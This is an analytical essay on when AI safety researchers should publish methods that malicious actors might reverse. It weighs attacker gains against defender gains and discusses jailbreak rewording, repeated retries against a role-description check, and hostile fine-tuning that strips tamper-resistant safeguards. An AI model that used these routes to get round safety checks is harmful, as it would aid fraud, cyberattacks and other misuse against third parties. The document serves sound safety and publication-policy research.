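Hosted models need a separate estimate, because an outsider can't edit their weights. The alternative is often to ask the model for help. In Hadley's pilot of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, around a third of the responses to single harmful requests gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return. Changing the stated purpose from explicitly harmful to research raised the share of requests that the models fulfilled from 17% to 42%. If these results hold up, the help a malicious actor would get from a paper on a hosted model's internal defences has to be compared with the help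 they could get by rewording the question. However, the figures come from a first trial by the organisation that promotes the benchmark, and average results for a mostly open-weight sample may not describe the best-defended hosted models.

OpenAI made such a comparison before releasing its open-weight model, gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with models that were already available. It did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but not substantially so. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

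Researchers can apply this design to their own safety method by reversing the method as effectively as possible on a harmless substitute, trying the best public alternative on the same model, and comparing the results and the cost. One weakness is that every release raises the baseline for the next, so each new model or method may look like a small addition even when all of them together make a large difference.

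### A narrowing gap and automated discovery

Open-weight models are now only a little behind the best hosted ones, which affects these estimates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at "only several months", and in May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated it at about four months.

The lag in a particular skill can differ greatly from the average lag. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes government tests of a later Moonshot model. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The leading American models averaged 28.5. The steps vary in difficulty, so these numbers don't directly measure danger, but a malicious actor limited to open-weight models was at a clear disadvantage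 in cyberattacks.

The effect of the shorter lag on the risks of publication has to be inferred. It probably raises the risk from papers that show how to make open-weight models harmful, since the same reversal now produces a more capable harmful model. But it probably lowers the risk from papers that reveal how to get past a hosted model's defences, since a patient malicious actor can wait a few months for an open-weight model of similar ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar hosted ones. A paper whose method was tested only on an open-weight model may therefore help someone attack a hosted model too.

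In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI systems can now find safety methods themselves. Someone could presumably have such a system search instead for changes that make a model less safe. That would speed up independent discovery and reduce what a malicious actor gains from any particular paper. This is again an inference, and it applies mainly to people who can pay for many experiments and know what they are looking for.

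AI systems could also make published methods easier to apply, because a person who couldn't previously turn a paper into working code may be able to ask an AI system to do it. The people helped by publication would then be less skilled, but not necessarily fewer, since fewer experts would need the paper but more novices could use it. Providers of hosted models can monitor for such requests and refuse them. Nobody will be able to do this once open-weight models acquire the same research skills, which could take only months if they keep following hosted models as closely as they do now.

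### Harm from methods that work as intended

All the estimates so far assume that a malicious actor has to reverse the method or get around a defence. Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a safety method can also help malicious actors by working as intended. They are concerned mainly with artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans at virtually every kind of thinking, though they say present systems might pose a milder version of the problem.

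One argument is that nobody can carry out a long, complicated plan with an AI that doesn't reliably do what they want. Alignment techniques provide that reliability by bringing an AI's behaviour into line with the goals of its developers or users. Some of the people who benefit will have harmful goals. Better alignment may therefore make an AI less likely to act against everyone's wishes but more likely to carry out the wishes of someone malicious.

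Alignment methods could help malicious actors in two ways. First, users could misuse the model. Training on human feedback makes a model more helpful and honest, which makes it a better source of dangerous information. Developers also train models to be harmless, but users keep finding ways around that training. Second, the designers who train the model could misuse it, since they can change its goals as they like. So could anyone who coerces them or steals the weights.

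One objection is that developers could align an AI with everyone's interests, so that its user couldn't use it to exploit anyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this is possible in principle and conclude that alignment does not by definition lead to misuse. But they reply that, in practice, many people could use the same techniques to overwrite the AI's original goals.

A highly capable AI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed, but developers seem unlikely to build one. Training may only partly succeed, leaving an AI that follows instructions well but is poor at refusing harmful requests. Customers also prefer an assistant that does as they ask. Some safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct their goals after training, and an AI that accepts correction from its developers might also accept it from a malicious actor.

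Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative" and acknowledge that they examined only a few techniques in a fast-changing field. Their conclusion is plausible for those techniques, but it concerns the combined effect of a whole line of research, which is much larger than the effect of one paper. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to make models follow instructions, so they would probably have developed much of this control even if safety researchers had published nothing.

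The estimate should include malicious users who would apply the method as published, as well as those who would reverse it, especially if the paper gives people substantially more control over what a model does. Direct use adds little to the estimate if the method only makes a model refuse more reliably, because a malicious user gains nothing from a refusal.

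## Estimating how much publication would help defenders, and weighing the two

Publishing a safety method can help malicious actors and still reduce harm overall, if it helps defenders more. Defenders include model developers, hosting providers, researchers and the people whom malicious actors target. Their gain is at least as hard to estimate as the attackers', because it depends on what many readers do with the method.

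### The case for publishing

People who favour publication usually assume that developers will adopt the method, outsiders will find its faults, other researchers will build defences against its reversal, and secrecy would have failed anyway. Even if these assumptions hold for safety research in general, they may not hold for a particular paper.

Adoption matters most, because a safety method that nobody uses prevents no harm. An inexpensive method that works on existing models has a good chance of being adopted. A method that slows a model down or makes it refuse more harmless requests will lose a company customers, whether or not the method is published. Authors should also ask whether adoption requires publication. If a handful of companies account for most of the harm the method addresses, the authors could share it with those companies privately. Publication does more good when the potential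 users are numerous or unknown, such as small firms that adapt open-weight models for their own products.

Outsiders sometimes find faults that the original researchers missed. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues published an explanation of how neural networks learn group operations, which come from abstract algebra. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations were incomplete and offered a broader one that included them. Barez and colleagues cite this case as a warning that even rigorous explanations of how a model works may need revision. It also supports openness, since the later teams could hardly have corrected the first explanation if it had not been published.

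Such checking may be less common than advocates of openness suppose. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval for the share citing such a check runs from 0% to 27.8%, and Navaie did all the coding alone. A new paper also can't cite checks that its publication makes possible, so the pilot is weak evidence of what outsiders do afterwards. It suggests that safety researchers seldom get independent checks before they publish. Only one of the ten papers met the pilot's standard for transparency, and outsiders will struggle to check work whose code and data they can't see.

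A method can sometimes be checked without being published. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal for one of the largest machine-learning conferences, would let a confidential panel or approved auditors examine material that is too risky to release. The panel could also decide that the material wasn't sensitive enough to justify the restriction. A few auditors can repeat the main experiment and look for familiar kinds of error, but they are less likely than a whole field to find an unexpected one. The need for outside checking is therefore a strong argument for giving some outsiders access, but a weaker one for publication.

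Publishing research so that others can develop countermeasures has a mixed record. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that generates fake news, so that others could study the threat and prepare defences. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how the team filtered Grover's articles through a detector and found that those that passed were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many such examples. Anyone who has the detector can filter in the same way, so releasing it publicly may help the people it was meant to catch.

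OpenAI's attempt to withhold GPT-2 in 2019 is the usual example of secrecy failing. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version, partly to demonstrate that a malicious actor could easily do the same. They showed that skilled people outside OpenAI could reproduce the work, but not that any malicious actor had done so or was about to. Until they published, anyone else who wanted the model would have had to build it themselves. Secrecy that lasts only months can still be useful if defenders use the time to prepare.

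### Security by obscurity

Many researchers reject secrecy on a principle taken from computer security, that a system's safety should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Relying on that ignorance is called security by obscurity. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the objection to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military communication system should stay secure even if it falls into enemy hands. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later made the same point: "The enemy knows the system being used."

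The argument against secrecy is that a malicious actor may find a flaw in a system even if no one announces it. Hiding the system also keeps away friendly experts who might have found the flaw first, and it can give the owners false confidence, so that they neglect better protections.

Hall and colleagues illustrate the benefits of openness with the history of anonymised data. Organisations used to publish sensitive records, including census data, students' records and Netflix users' viewing histories, believing that nobody could identify the people in them. Some experts had doubts, but organisations took the risk seriously only after researchers published demonstrations that identified people in such records. Organisations then became more cautious, and researchers developed differential privacy, a mathematical way to reason about how much a dataset reveals about any individual. However,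 the data already released could not be recalled, and neither will a safety paper be recallable if its authors later regret publishing it.

Hall and colleagues accept that hiding how a well-protected system works may make it harder to attack. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, but they don't demand that owners disclose every detail. They also repeat the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the problems found. Publishing a method on a website that nobody visits therefore doesn't provide this benefit.

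Kerckhoffs's advice was meant for someone designing a defence, so it applies well to a monitor that checks a model for signs of deception, but poorly to knowledge of how to do harm. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of 1960s research on enriching uranium, which would have helped countries build bombs if published, but would not have helped anyone build better bunkers. If reversing a safety method directly produces a harmful model, the paper describes both a defence and a way to do harm, and Kerckhoffs's argument covers only the defence.

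Hall and colleagues identify another limit, which they say has no good parallel in security research. Developers train AI systems to score well on some measure, and people who know the measure can game it. If a group publishes its exact test for whether a model is safe, a developer could train a model that passes but is still dangerous in other ways. The test would then be less useful even to honest people.

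The legal scholar Peter Swire tried to work out when secrecy helps. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), a message announcing his article on the subject, he contrasted the computer expert's slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the military's "loose lips sink ships". Both can be right, according to Shevlane and Dafoe's summary of his explanation, because software flaws are hard to hide and news of them prompts programmers to fix the code. But an army that has laid land mines can learn little from outsiders about where to put them, so publishing their location mostly helps the enemy.

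Swire's model also includes how much an attacker learns from each attack (Shostack + Friends Blog, *Swire on Disclosure*, 2004). This probably makes secrets about chatbots short-lived, because an attacker can send a hosted model thousands of slightly different requests and learn something from each reply, and can experiment on an open-weight model without anyone noticing. Secrecy is likely to last longer when the attacker has no reason to suspect there is anything to look for.

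### What determines the defenders' gain

To estimate how much a paper would help defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe start with what defenders would know without it. A paper can give them a new idea for a defence or alert them to a danger. If a technology has one obvious misuse, the alert is redundant. The alert is more valuable if the technology has many hidden weaknesses and the paper reveals one that defenders had overlooked.

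Large companies may already know more than the authors expect. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the defenders are sometimes big technology firms, such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and may be the most likely to make the discovery independently. The leading AI companies may therefore learn little from a paper on a safety method, while smaller developers learn a lot. Smaller developers may also find it harder to put the method into practice. If so, clear instructions and working code would make the paper more useful to them, but would also increase the risk from malicious actors with similar skill.

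How much publication would help defenders depends partly on whether an effective defence is possible, and on how many more people would work on one after reading the paper. A superficial change can fix some weaknesses, but reversibility is often part of how a safety method works, so removing it would mean removing the method.

A defence must then reach the people who need it. A company can change its website's code for everyone at once, but other defences require millions of people to change their habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice by phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful in ordinary life and which no software update can change. If someone reverses a safety method to produce a model that is good at fraud, much of the defence will have to come from banks, employers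 and families.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They wrote in 2020, when the most prominent worry was machine-written fake news, and called their analysis preliminary. Publishing safety methods should be better for security than publishing AI research in general, because a safety paper gives defenders a usable defence, whereas a paper on a new text generator may give them only a warning.

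### Software flaws, pathogens and master keys

The case for disclosure is strongest for software flaws. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a software maker can often patch a flaw within weeks, the patch removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so publication helps them less. Publishing seems reasonable once the maker has had time to prepare the patch.

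Research that shows how to make a dangerous virus is different because there may be no good defence. Shevlane and Dafoe mention HIV, which had no vaccine when they wrote. Publishing such research is easier to justify if scientists could develop a treatment within a reasonable time. Even then, someone has to manufacture the treatment and get it to patients, which takes far longer than updating a program.

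Locks are a more complicated example. In many offices, schools and apartment buildings, each door has its own key and a master key opens them all. Blaze (2003), in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, warned that anyone with the key to a single lock could make the master key, with little skill and without leaving evidence. Shevlane and Dafoe quote his admission that there was no simple or completely effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys. Giving them up would mean replacing locks by hand all over the world, so Shevlane and Dafoe's framework seems to count against publication.

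The history of the flaw makes publication look better. *Locks and Full Disclosure* recounts that locksmiths and criminals had known the technique for over a century, while the customers who bought the locks had not. Blaze added on a cryptography mailing list that manufacturers had developed resistant designs, but these had failed in the market because users and locksmiths didn't know about the problem. Publication probably helped some new attackers, such as dishonest tenants, but it also let building owners decide for the first time whether the risk justified the cost of better locks.

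The table extends the comparison to the reversal of a safety method:

| Case | Do defenders already know? | Is there a fix? | Can it reach those at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Often not | Usually, within weeks | Yes, by automatic update |
| Dangerous virus | Varies | Sometimes not | Slowly |
| Master-key lock | Locksmiths did, customers did not | Yes, but it is costly | Lock by lock |
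| Reversal on a hosted model | Large providers may | Often, by limiting what users can change | Yes, through the provider |
| Reversal on an open-weight model | Varies | Possibly, for future models | Not for copies already downloaded |

For hosted models, a reversible method resembles a software flaw. The provider can withdraw a risky setting or screen what users submit, which protects everyone at once. For open-weight models, it is more like a flaw in master-key locks. The problem is worse than with locks, though, because the owner of a weak lock wants to replace it, while a malicious actor who has a harmful model wants to keep it, and the developer can't recall the copies. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better model for the field than computer security, because flaws in AI are so hard to fix.

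Developers can still protect models they have not yet released. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, who removed material about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted relearning the material even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. This is encouraging, but the experiments covered only small models and one subject, and a filtered model may still obtain the missing information through a search tool. A paper that warns of a reversal may therefore help developers protect future open-weight models, but not those already released.

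### Combining the estimates

A simple sum puts the two sides together:

change in harm = n(q₁ − q₀)h − rH

The first term is the marginal risk, simplified to a single group of malicious actors. Here n is the number who try to cause harm, q₀ is each one's chance of success without publication, q₁ is the chance with it, and h is the harm from each success. In the second term, H is all the harm the safety method addresses, and r is the share of it publication prevents. A negative result means publication reduces harm overall.

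Suppose that 50 malicious actors try, that publication raises each one's chance of success from 10% to 12%, and that each success does one unit of harm. Suppose also that the harm the method addresses comes to 40 units. All these numbers are invented. If publication prevents 5% of that harm, the sum is

50 × (0.12 − 0.10) × 1 − 0.05 × 40 = 1 − 2 = −1

and harm falls by one unit. If it prevents only 2%, the sum is

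50 × (0.12 − 0.10) × 1 − 0.02 × 40 = 1 − 0.8 = +0.2

and harm rises slightly. The break-even point is 2.5%.

Authors can estimate r more easily by splitting it into two parts. Suppose the developers who adopt the method because of the paper are responsible for 10% of the harm, and the method prevents half of the harm from their models. Then r is 5%. If the method prevents only a fifth of that harm, r is 2%. The 10% excludes developers who would have invented the method themselves or learned of it privately. Authors can investigate the first part by asking developers whether they would use the method, and the second by testing how well it works on models like theirs.

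Estimates about attackers can change the answer even more. If someone turns the paper into an easy tool and the chance of success rises to 20%, publication adds 5 units of harm and would have to prevent 12.5% of the harm the method addresses to break even. If the chance rises only to 12% but 500 people try, the added harm is 10 units and the break-even share is 25%. Authors are unlikely to know n to within a factor of ten. A sensible approach is to choose a low and a high value for each quantity and see whether the sign of the result changes. If publication looks beneficial even with pessimistic values, more precise estimates would add little. If the sign changes, the authors know which estimate the decision depends on.

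Both terms must also cover the same period. A provider may discover a reversal on its hosted model after a few weeks and block it, which lowers q₁ again, but q₁ may stay high for years on downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The benefit can also take time, because developers may not use the method until they train their next model. An estimate that covers only the first few months could therefore miss most of the gain from publication, most of the harm, or both.

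### What the sum cannot settle

A small chance of catastrophe can outweigh everything else in the calculation. In the example where harm falls by one unit, suppose that publication also raises the chance of a disaster worth 50,000 units by one in 10,000. That adds 5 units of expected harm, and publication looks clearly wrong. If the added chance is one in a million, it adds only 0.05 units and does not change the conclusion. The authors have no evidence that could establish which of these probabilities is right.

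Navaie argues that when a few extreme outcomes account for most of the possible loss, the average loss is a poor guide. Commercial aviation deals with this by aiming for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Navaie doesn't think alignment researchers can calculate anything similar, because they lack records of past failures, a complete list of the ways a system can fail, and systems that stay the same from year to year. He proposes instead that a claim of safety should need stronger evidence the more severe and harder to undo the possible failure is. His proposal is about AI systems, but it also suits an author's claim that a paper is safe to publish.

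The rule does not always favour withholding. If a safety method might help prevent a disaster, keeping it from developers also carries a catastrophic risk. An author who counts a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster on only one side of the comparison has decided the result in advance. It is better to look for a plausible sequence of events leading from the method's reversal to catastrophe, and another leading from non-publication to catastrophe. If the author can describe only the first, and it leaves out no step that malicious actors would find hard, a small estimate of expected harm is not enough to justify publication.

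The sum also omits the benefits of open science that are unrelated to security. Shevlane and Dafoe list several, including economic growth, scientific progress, better oversight of research spending and more public control over what scientists do. They say these benefits could justify publishing a result even when publication makes misuse somewhat worse. Openness also lets outsiders see what AI companies are working on, which they need to know to hold the companies to account. These benefits could easily outweigh a loss of 0.2 units in the invented example, but there is no agreed way to measure them in the same units as harm to fraud victims.

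The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. The authors get a publication and developers get a better product, while the added harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. Some people would accept this whenever total harm falls. Others would say the authors owe more to those they put at risk, such as help with defences against the reversal.

### When several groups can publish

The estimate so far has concerned one group of authors, but several groups often discover similar methods at about the same time, and any one of them can make the knowledge public. This creates a problem even if every group is careful and well-meaning.

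Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that publishing a certain method would do more harm than good. Each group estimates the value of publishing, and each estimate contains some random error. If each group has a probability p of wrongly deciding to publish, and N groups decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

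P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each group independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is 10% with one group, 41% with five and 65% with ten. The outcome depends on the most optimistic group's judgement rather than the typical group's, because only one group needs to publish for the method to become public.

The formula assumes that the groups' errors are independent, but groups that read the same papers and consult the same advisers will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, they would all publish or all refrain, and the chance of a wrong publication would stay at 10% however many groups there were. The real figure probably lies between 10% and the formula's result. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that everybody cares only about the common good, but researchers gain jobs and reputations from publishing. That probably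 makes each group more likely to publish when it shouldn't, which would push the figure up.

One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples is the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which four governments are thought to have known and kept secret until the late 1970s. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether this was a mistake. Either way, the staff were able to override the four governments' decision because publishing takes only one willing party.

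Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which groups in this situation make themselves less likely to act alone. One way to do this is to share their evidence and reasoning with each other. This can resolve disagreements, but the groups may not know of each other, and discussing the method may spread dangerous information.

A group can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by asking what it would conclude if it knew that every other group able to publish had decided against it. In that case its estimate would probably be too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues worked out how much caution this calls for in a simple model where the true values and the errors are both normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one. A lone group should act whenever its estimate is above zero. With two groups, each should act only if its estimate is above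 0.54, and with four groups, only if it is above 1. The exact thresholds depend on the assumptions, but in general a slightly favourable estimate isn't enough when others could publish the same thing.

The remaining way is to let somebody else decide. Researchers could follow an existing rule, hold a vote among the groups or, if a vote is impossible, imagine how it would go. There are precedents in biology. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could agree on safety rules. They settled the rules together at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help someone make biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for that danger.

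A team can describe its safety method in confidence to a few knowledgeable outsiders and ask whether they would publish it. If most say no, the team has a good reason to wait, even if its own estimate favours publishing. If other groups haven't published the method, that is harder to interpret, because they may have found it and decided against publishing, or they may never have thought of it.

An obvious objection is that progress often depends on people who ignore the majority. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of such people better than their failures, and that the vote could include members of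 the public as well as officials. They add that the unilateralist's curse could be real even if people in the past were too timid for other reasons.

The objection is strongest when the people consulted would benefit from keeping the work unpublished. If a paper would show that several companies' safeguards don't work, a vote among those companies isn't a good test of whether publication would benefit the public. For a new safety method, it should be easier to find advisers who have nothing to lose from publication, and consulting them may delay it by only a few weeks.

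The same problem can also suppress good papers. Bostrom and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies when any one party can block an action. If ten co-authors, funders and managers each have a veto and an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a beneficial paper, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is 65%. An organisation that responds to the curse by adding reviewers with a veto may publish fewer harmful papers but block more beneficial ones.

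### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Researchers who want to publish often say that another group will soon publish the same result, so their own decision makes no difference. The successful reconstruction of GPT-2 makes this argument seem plausible, and it is sometimes correct.

If another group would publish the same paper in six months, publishing now gives malicious actors the method six months earlier, but it does the same for developers. The prospect of the other paper therefore reduces both the harms and the benefits of publishing now. If both shrink in proportion, a paper that does more harm than good still does so, over a shorter time. The prospect of the other paper strengthens the case for publication only if the two groups would publish differently. For example, the other group might release a dangerous tool along with its paper, while the first group would release only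 the safe parts and warn developers beforehand.

Shevlane and Dafoe object that researchers should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" instead of considering only their own choice. If ten groups each publish because they expect the others to, they make that expectation come true only by acting on it. The result may stay private for much longer if all ten adopt a rule against publishing that kind of work.

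This reply is persuasive when a group is guessing about what others will do, and when the field is small enough for a rule to have some effect. It is less persuasive when the group knows that a competitor has already submitted the same result and won't reconsider. Withholding then delays the result by at most a few months, and the group might do more good by using that time to tell developers about it. Nobody can expect every capable group to follow an unwritten rule, particularly if some have never heard of it.

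Shevlane and Dafoe apply their reply to existing publications too. They don't want researchers to excuse a paper because it adds only a little to what is already in print. Taken literally, this would mean ignoring existing knowledge when estimating marginal risk. But small additions can accumulate, and a researcher can account for this by making the estimate twice, once for the paper alone and once for the whole line of work it belongs to. If the paper looks harmless but the line of work does not, the researcher should raise the matter with the other groups working on it before adding to it.

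## Designing a method so that misuse is harder

Authors can often redesign a method before they publish it so that reversing it takes more work. The extra work can discourage some people and exhaust the money or patience of others. It can also delay misuse, which gives defenders time to prepare, and expose an attempt, for example when a provider notices that one account keeps submitting instructions that its checks reject.

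Making misuse harder can't stop someone who controls the model, the software around it and the computer it runs on. That person can delete a check and experiment for as long as they like with nobody watching. Safeguards built into the model's weights are harder to remove, but enough further training on enough data can undo those too. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a defence can at most make the work onerous.

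### Role assignment as an example

In the role-assignment method of Zhou and colleagues, a model and its critics adopt the values of a mother and a school principal. The method is a useful example because it is simple, effective and easy to reverse. The main experiments allowed two rounds of criticism and revision.

The researchers argue that a list of written principles will always miss some cases and doesn't specify when each principle applies, whereas a familiar role conveys both the values and when they matter. They had a language model suggest candidate roles from areas of life such as family, education and government, then tested each role alone before trying 30 pairs. Mother and principal performed best.

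The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak for the five models in the main experiments:

| Model | No role | Role instruction only | Role instruction and critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.4 | 59.0 | 3.6 |
| Gemma3-12B | 78.4 | 59.0 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.2 | 35.4 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.9 | 20.0 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.8 | 16.0 | 3.0 |

Most of DeepSeek-V3's improvement came from the critics. The roles mattered too, since critics working from written principles reduced its unsafe answers only to 32%. Two rounds of criticism added a modest amount of time, raising Qwen3-8B's average response time from 3.7 to 4.4 seconds on another benchmark.

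The paper's five main benchmarks all measure safety, and none measures how often the method refuses harmless requests. One of its examples of success is a refusal to explain how someone might discredit legitimate voices of dissent. A journalist or human-rights worker could have good reason to ask that question.

Someone who reversed the method with a malicious role would also have to give the critics that role or leave them out. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how much less safe the reversed method would make a model. They tested only their proposed remedy, in which a language model screens the role descriptions.

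### How well the check works

Qwen3 and GPT-3.5 each missed one of the 50 malicious descriptions in the test, while DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5 detected all of them. The paper doesn't give separate rates for the 25 subtle descriptions, the kind a careful malicious actor would write. The sample is also small, so a checker that misses one subtle description in ten would still catch all 25 about 7% of the time.

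The test contained no harmless roles, so the rate of false alarms is unknown, and that rate could determine whether a provider keeps the check switched on. Suppose users submit a million role descriptions, 1,000 of them malicious, and the check catches 95% of the malicious ones but also rejects 2% of the harmless ones. It would raise 950 correct alarms and 19,980 false ones, so more than 95% of the people it stopped would be innocent. They might include novelists inventing a villain and banks training staff to recognise a fraudster. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever malicious users are rare.

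Another weakness is that nobody wrote the test descriptions to defeat the check. Catching a euphemism is easier than stopping someone who revises a description after every rejection until it passes. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of passing, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider closes an account after three rejections, the chance falls to 14%. Most of the protection in this example comes from the provider's response to repeated attempts. The chance would be higher for someone who learns from each rejection or opens new accounts. A check on role descriptions would also miss a role that looks innocent and becomes harmful only in combination with a particular request, because the check doesn't examine requests.

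Authors could avoid much of this difficulty by designing a hosted service to offer a short list of approved roles instead of a text box, since the main experiments used the same two roles throughout. A fixed list would make the method less flexible. In a further experiment, having a language model rewrite the role description to suit each question raised DeepSeek-V3's safety score on one benchmark from 74.5% to 80%. Developers in other countries may also want different roles, since Zhou and colleagues warn that a role's effect can depend on culture and language. But a fixed list would stop malicious users from hiding harmful instructions in the role description, though not necessarily elsewhere.

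### How much misuse a check leaves

A check can stop only the misuse that passes through it. Let s be the share of attempted misuse that goes through a service running the check, and d the share of those attempts that the check detects. The share of misuse remaining is

1 − sd

If 60% of attempts go through such a service and the check detects 95% of them, the remaining share is

1 − 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.43

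or 43%. A perfect check would still leave 40%. Bringing 90% of attempts under the existing check would leave only 14.5%, so an author who wants to reduce misuse may do better to persuade more services to run the check than to improve it. When a malicious actor runs a private copy, s is zero for that actor and all of the misuse remains.

More than 43% of the misuse may remain, because the formula assumes that people give up when the check stops them. If half of them switch to a private copy and succeed, about 72% remains. Some of those who switch would have to use a weaker model, which may limit what they can do. However, four of the five models in the role-assignment experiments were open-weight, including DeepSeek-V3, which gave the main result. A malicious actor can choose whether to run the check on those models.

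### Self-destructing models

Users can remove a check outside an open-weight model, so researchers have tried to make the weights themselves harder to misuse. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) made an early proposal for a model that stays useful for its intended purpose but resists training for a harmful one. They aimed to make harmful adaptation so difficult that an attacker would rather start from scratch.

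Their method rehearses the attack. At each stage of training, the developer takes a temporary copy of the model, trains the copy on the harmful task for K steps (small updates to the weights), and measures how well it has learned. The developer then adjusts the original model so that the next simulated attack will do worse. In simplified form, training looks for starting weights θ that minimise

L_desired(θ) − (1/K) Σ L_harmful(θₖ)

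where L is the model's error on a task and θₖ stands for the weights after k steps of the simulated attack. The first term keeps the model good at the desired task. The minus sign favours starting weights from which the harmful task remains hard to learn.

The experiment used a very small language model and a collection of professional biographies. The researchers wanted the model to identify each person's profession but not their gender. They replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even an untrained model could learn to identify gender from ten examples. They then attacked the model themselves, trying up to 50 training configurations each time. The protected model learned to identify gender no better than a model with random weights, and it could still identify professions. Rehearsing attacks of 16 steps was enough to resist real attacks of up to 1,000 steps. An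 older technique, which tries to erase the information without rehearsing the attack, had no apparent effect.

These results are good, but the test was very limited. The developer has to know the harmful task in advance and collect examples of it, which may themselves be hazardous. The experiment made the attacker's data less useful but didn't measure how much extra computing an attacker with plenty of data would need. Henderson and colleagues also accept that an attacker could escape the block by resetting parts of the model, though the attacker would then lose some of the expensive original training, which is the loss they hoped to impose.

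A malicious actor could in principle reverse self-destruction too. The procedure blocks whatever task the developer labels harmful, so the actor could label refusal training harmful and try to produce a model that resists being made safe. The experiment didn't test this, and the reversal might not work on a large model.

### Tamper-resistant training

Later researchers applied similar ideas to modern chatbots and called this tamper-resistant training. It usually aims to produce a model that keeps refusing harmful requests after someone has altered its weights or internal activity. Developers often report that these defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but according to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), outside testers have found that the best withstand only several hundred.

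*TamperBench* tests models and defences against the same set of attacks. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Some represented malicious attacks, and others ordinary customisation that might weaken safeguards by accident. For each combination of model and tampering, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. This limit matters because a damaged model may agree to everything and still be of no practical use to a malicious actor.

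They rated harmful answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant, specific and convincing. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The unprotected version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, reached 0.88. A defence called TAR, which also simulates attacks during training, lowered that worst case by 0.12, but it cut the model's score on the general test from 0.45 to about 0.18. Releasing the protected model would give honest users a much poorer model while hindering malicious users only slightly.

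The researchers also rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. They then adjusted two of the defences against a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and to training data that was only 2% harmful. One of them, Booster, cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but the score on a version of Llama fell only to 0.41. Under the full-strength attack, the score still reached at least 0.82 with every configuration of both defences.

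A malicious actor with a private copy of a model has no reason to stop training after 64 steps. A provider that lets customers train a hosted model could impose such limits and screen the data they submit, so these defences may be more useful on hosted training services than on the open-weight models they were meant to protect. This is an inference from one weakened attack on three models, and a provider would need to test it on its own service.

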